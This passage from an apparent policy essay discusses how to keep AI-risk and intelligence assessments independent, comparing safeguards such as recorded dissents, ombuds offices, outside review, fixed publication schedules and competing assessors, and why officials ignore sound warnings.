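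METR still needs a lab's permission to do this work, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October review of its research speed. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, although METR has published criticism of both companies.

### Five safeguards

Each of these safeguards limits a different power, and someone in charge can get around each one.

| Safeguard | How it works | How someone in charge can defeat it |
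|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissents | Readers see who disagrees and why | Dismiss the dissenters or withhold the whole document |
| Analytic ombuds | Analysts can report pressure without going through their managers | Control the ombuds's job or ignore the findings |
| Outside review with access | People with a different employer check the evidence | Restrict access or redact the results |
| Publication on a fixed schedule | Everyone notices a missing report | Publish something vague |
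| Several competing assessors | No single official can silence them all | Control the evidence they all need |

Recording dissents is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme didn't change the 2002 Estimate's conclusion, but it showed officials that the agencies disagreed. Gabbard could likewise have published the draft with her objections attached instead of cancelling it. A lab could let any member of its assessment team publish a page explaining why they would have chosen a higher or lower rating.

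An ombuds helps analysts whose objections are left out of the written assessment. But Curlee and Feinberg point out that ODNI's ombuds answers to the leaders who might pressure analysts. An ombuds at a lab should therefore report to board members who don't run the business, and should be able to publish a finding if the lab ignores it.

A fixed schedule works best when the law sets it. The U.S. Intelligence Community published its Annual Threat Assessment in March 2026, during ODNI's cuts, because Congress requires one. No law required Global Trends, so Gabbard could end it without asking anyone. The 2026 assessment also shows the limits of a legal deadline, because its page on AI gives no probabilities. A law on AI assessments would need to specify some of the questions as well as the date.

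Competing assessors are the best protection against a shared mistake. An essay in Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, argues that agencies that coordinate their assessments are good at removing factual errors but bad at anticipating sudden breaks. In the 1990s, while the Council focused on China's internal problems, a group of Pentagon analysts concluded that China wanted the means to overturn the American-led order. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) credits them with seeing this decades early. This is one success, chosen with hindsight, but it shows why a government might pay for a second opinion.

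Using several assessors adds less protection if they all depend on the same evidence. Suppose three teams each have a 30 percent chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.3³). If they all use test results supplied by the lab, and those results have a 20 percent chance of failing to show the danger, all three miss it at least 20 percent of the time. Access therefore matters more than the number of assessors. A law that gave at least one outside reviewer access on fixed dates would also stop labs from choosing when to invite a reviewer.

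### Sound warnings that officials ignore

Even an independent assessment may have no effect. Christoph Meyer, a professor of politics at King's College London, argues in an essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that foresight disappoints mainly because leaders don't want to use it, and partly because the analysis is poor. He cites warnings that proved right, such as the American Estimate of 1990 on the break-up of Yugoslavia. In 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service judged a new Taliban emirate the most likely longer-term outcome in Afghanistan, and the Taliban took power the next year.

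In Meyer's account, the most useful foresight is unwelcome because it challenges existing policies. It may reveal a weakness in defence or energy supplies that leaders feel they can't afford to fix. Leaders may also be preoccupied with managing their party, or afraid of how the press and public will react. Organisations then find ways to stop the analysis from being written or widely noticed, and often show little interest in learning from the surprise that follows.

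Meyer chose his successful warnings after the events, so they don't show how often such warnings are right. He also lists many failures by analysts, who underestimated both Russia's ambitions and Ukraine's ability to defend itself. But his explanation fits what happened to the classified prediction market, which analysts rarely cited.

The best argument for Clayton's two jobs is that an official who helps to set AI policy is more likely than other officials to read an assessment of AI. Meyer recommends that analysts describe opportunities as well as threats, and connect distant risks to something leaders can do now. For example, a warning that AI could help foreign hackers reach power stations by 2030 could include the cost of protecting the most exposed stations this year. He also wants foresight professionals to agree on what counts as good work, since lay readers can't easily distinguish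 thousands of hours of expert research from a scenario that a skilled writer produced in two days with AI tools.

Governments could make warnings harder to ignore by requiring a written reply. For example, the responsible minister could have sixty days to accept each main judgment or explain why not. The minister could still reject a sound warning, but reviewers could later compare the reasons with what happened.
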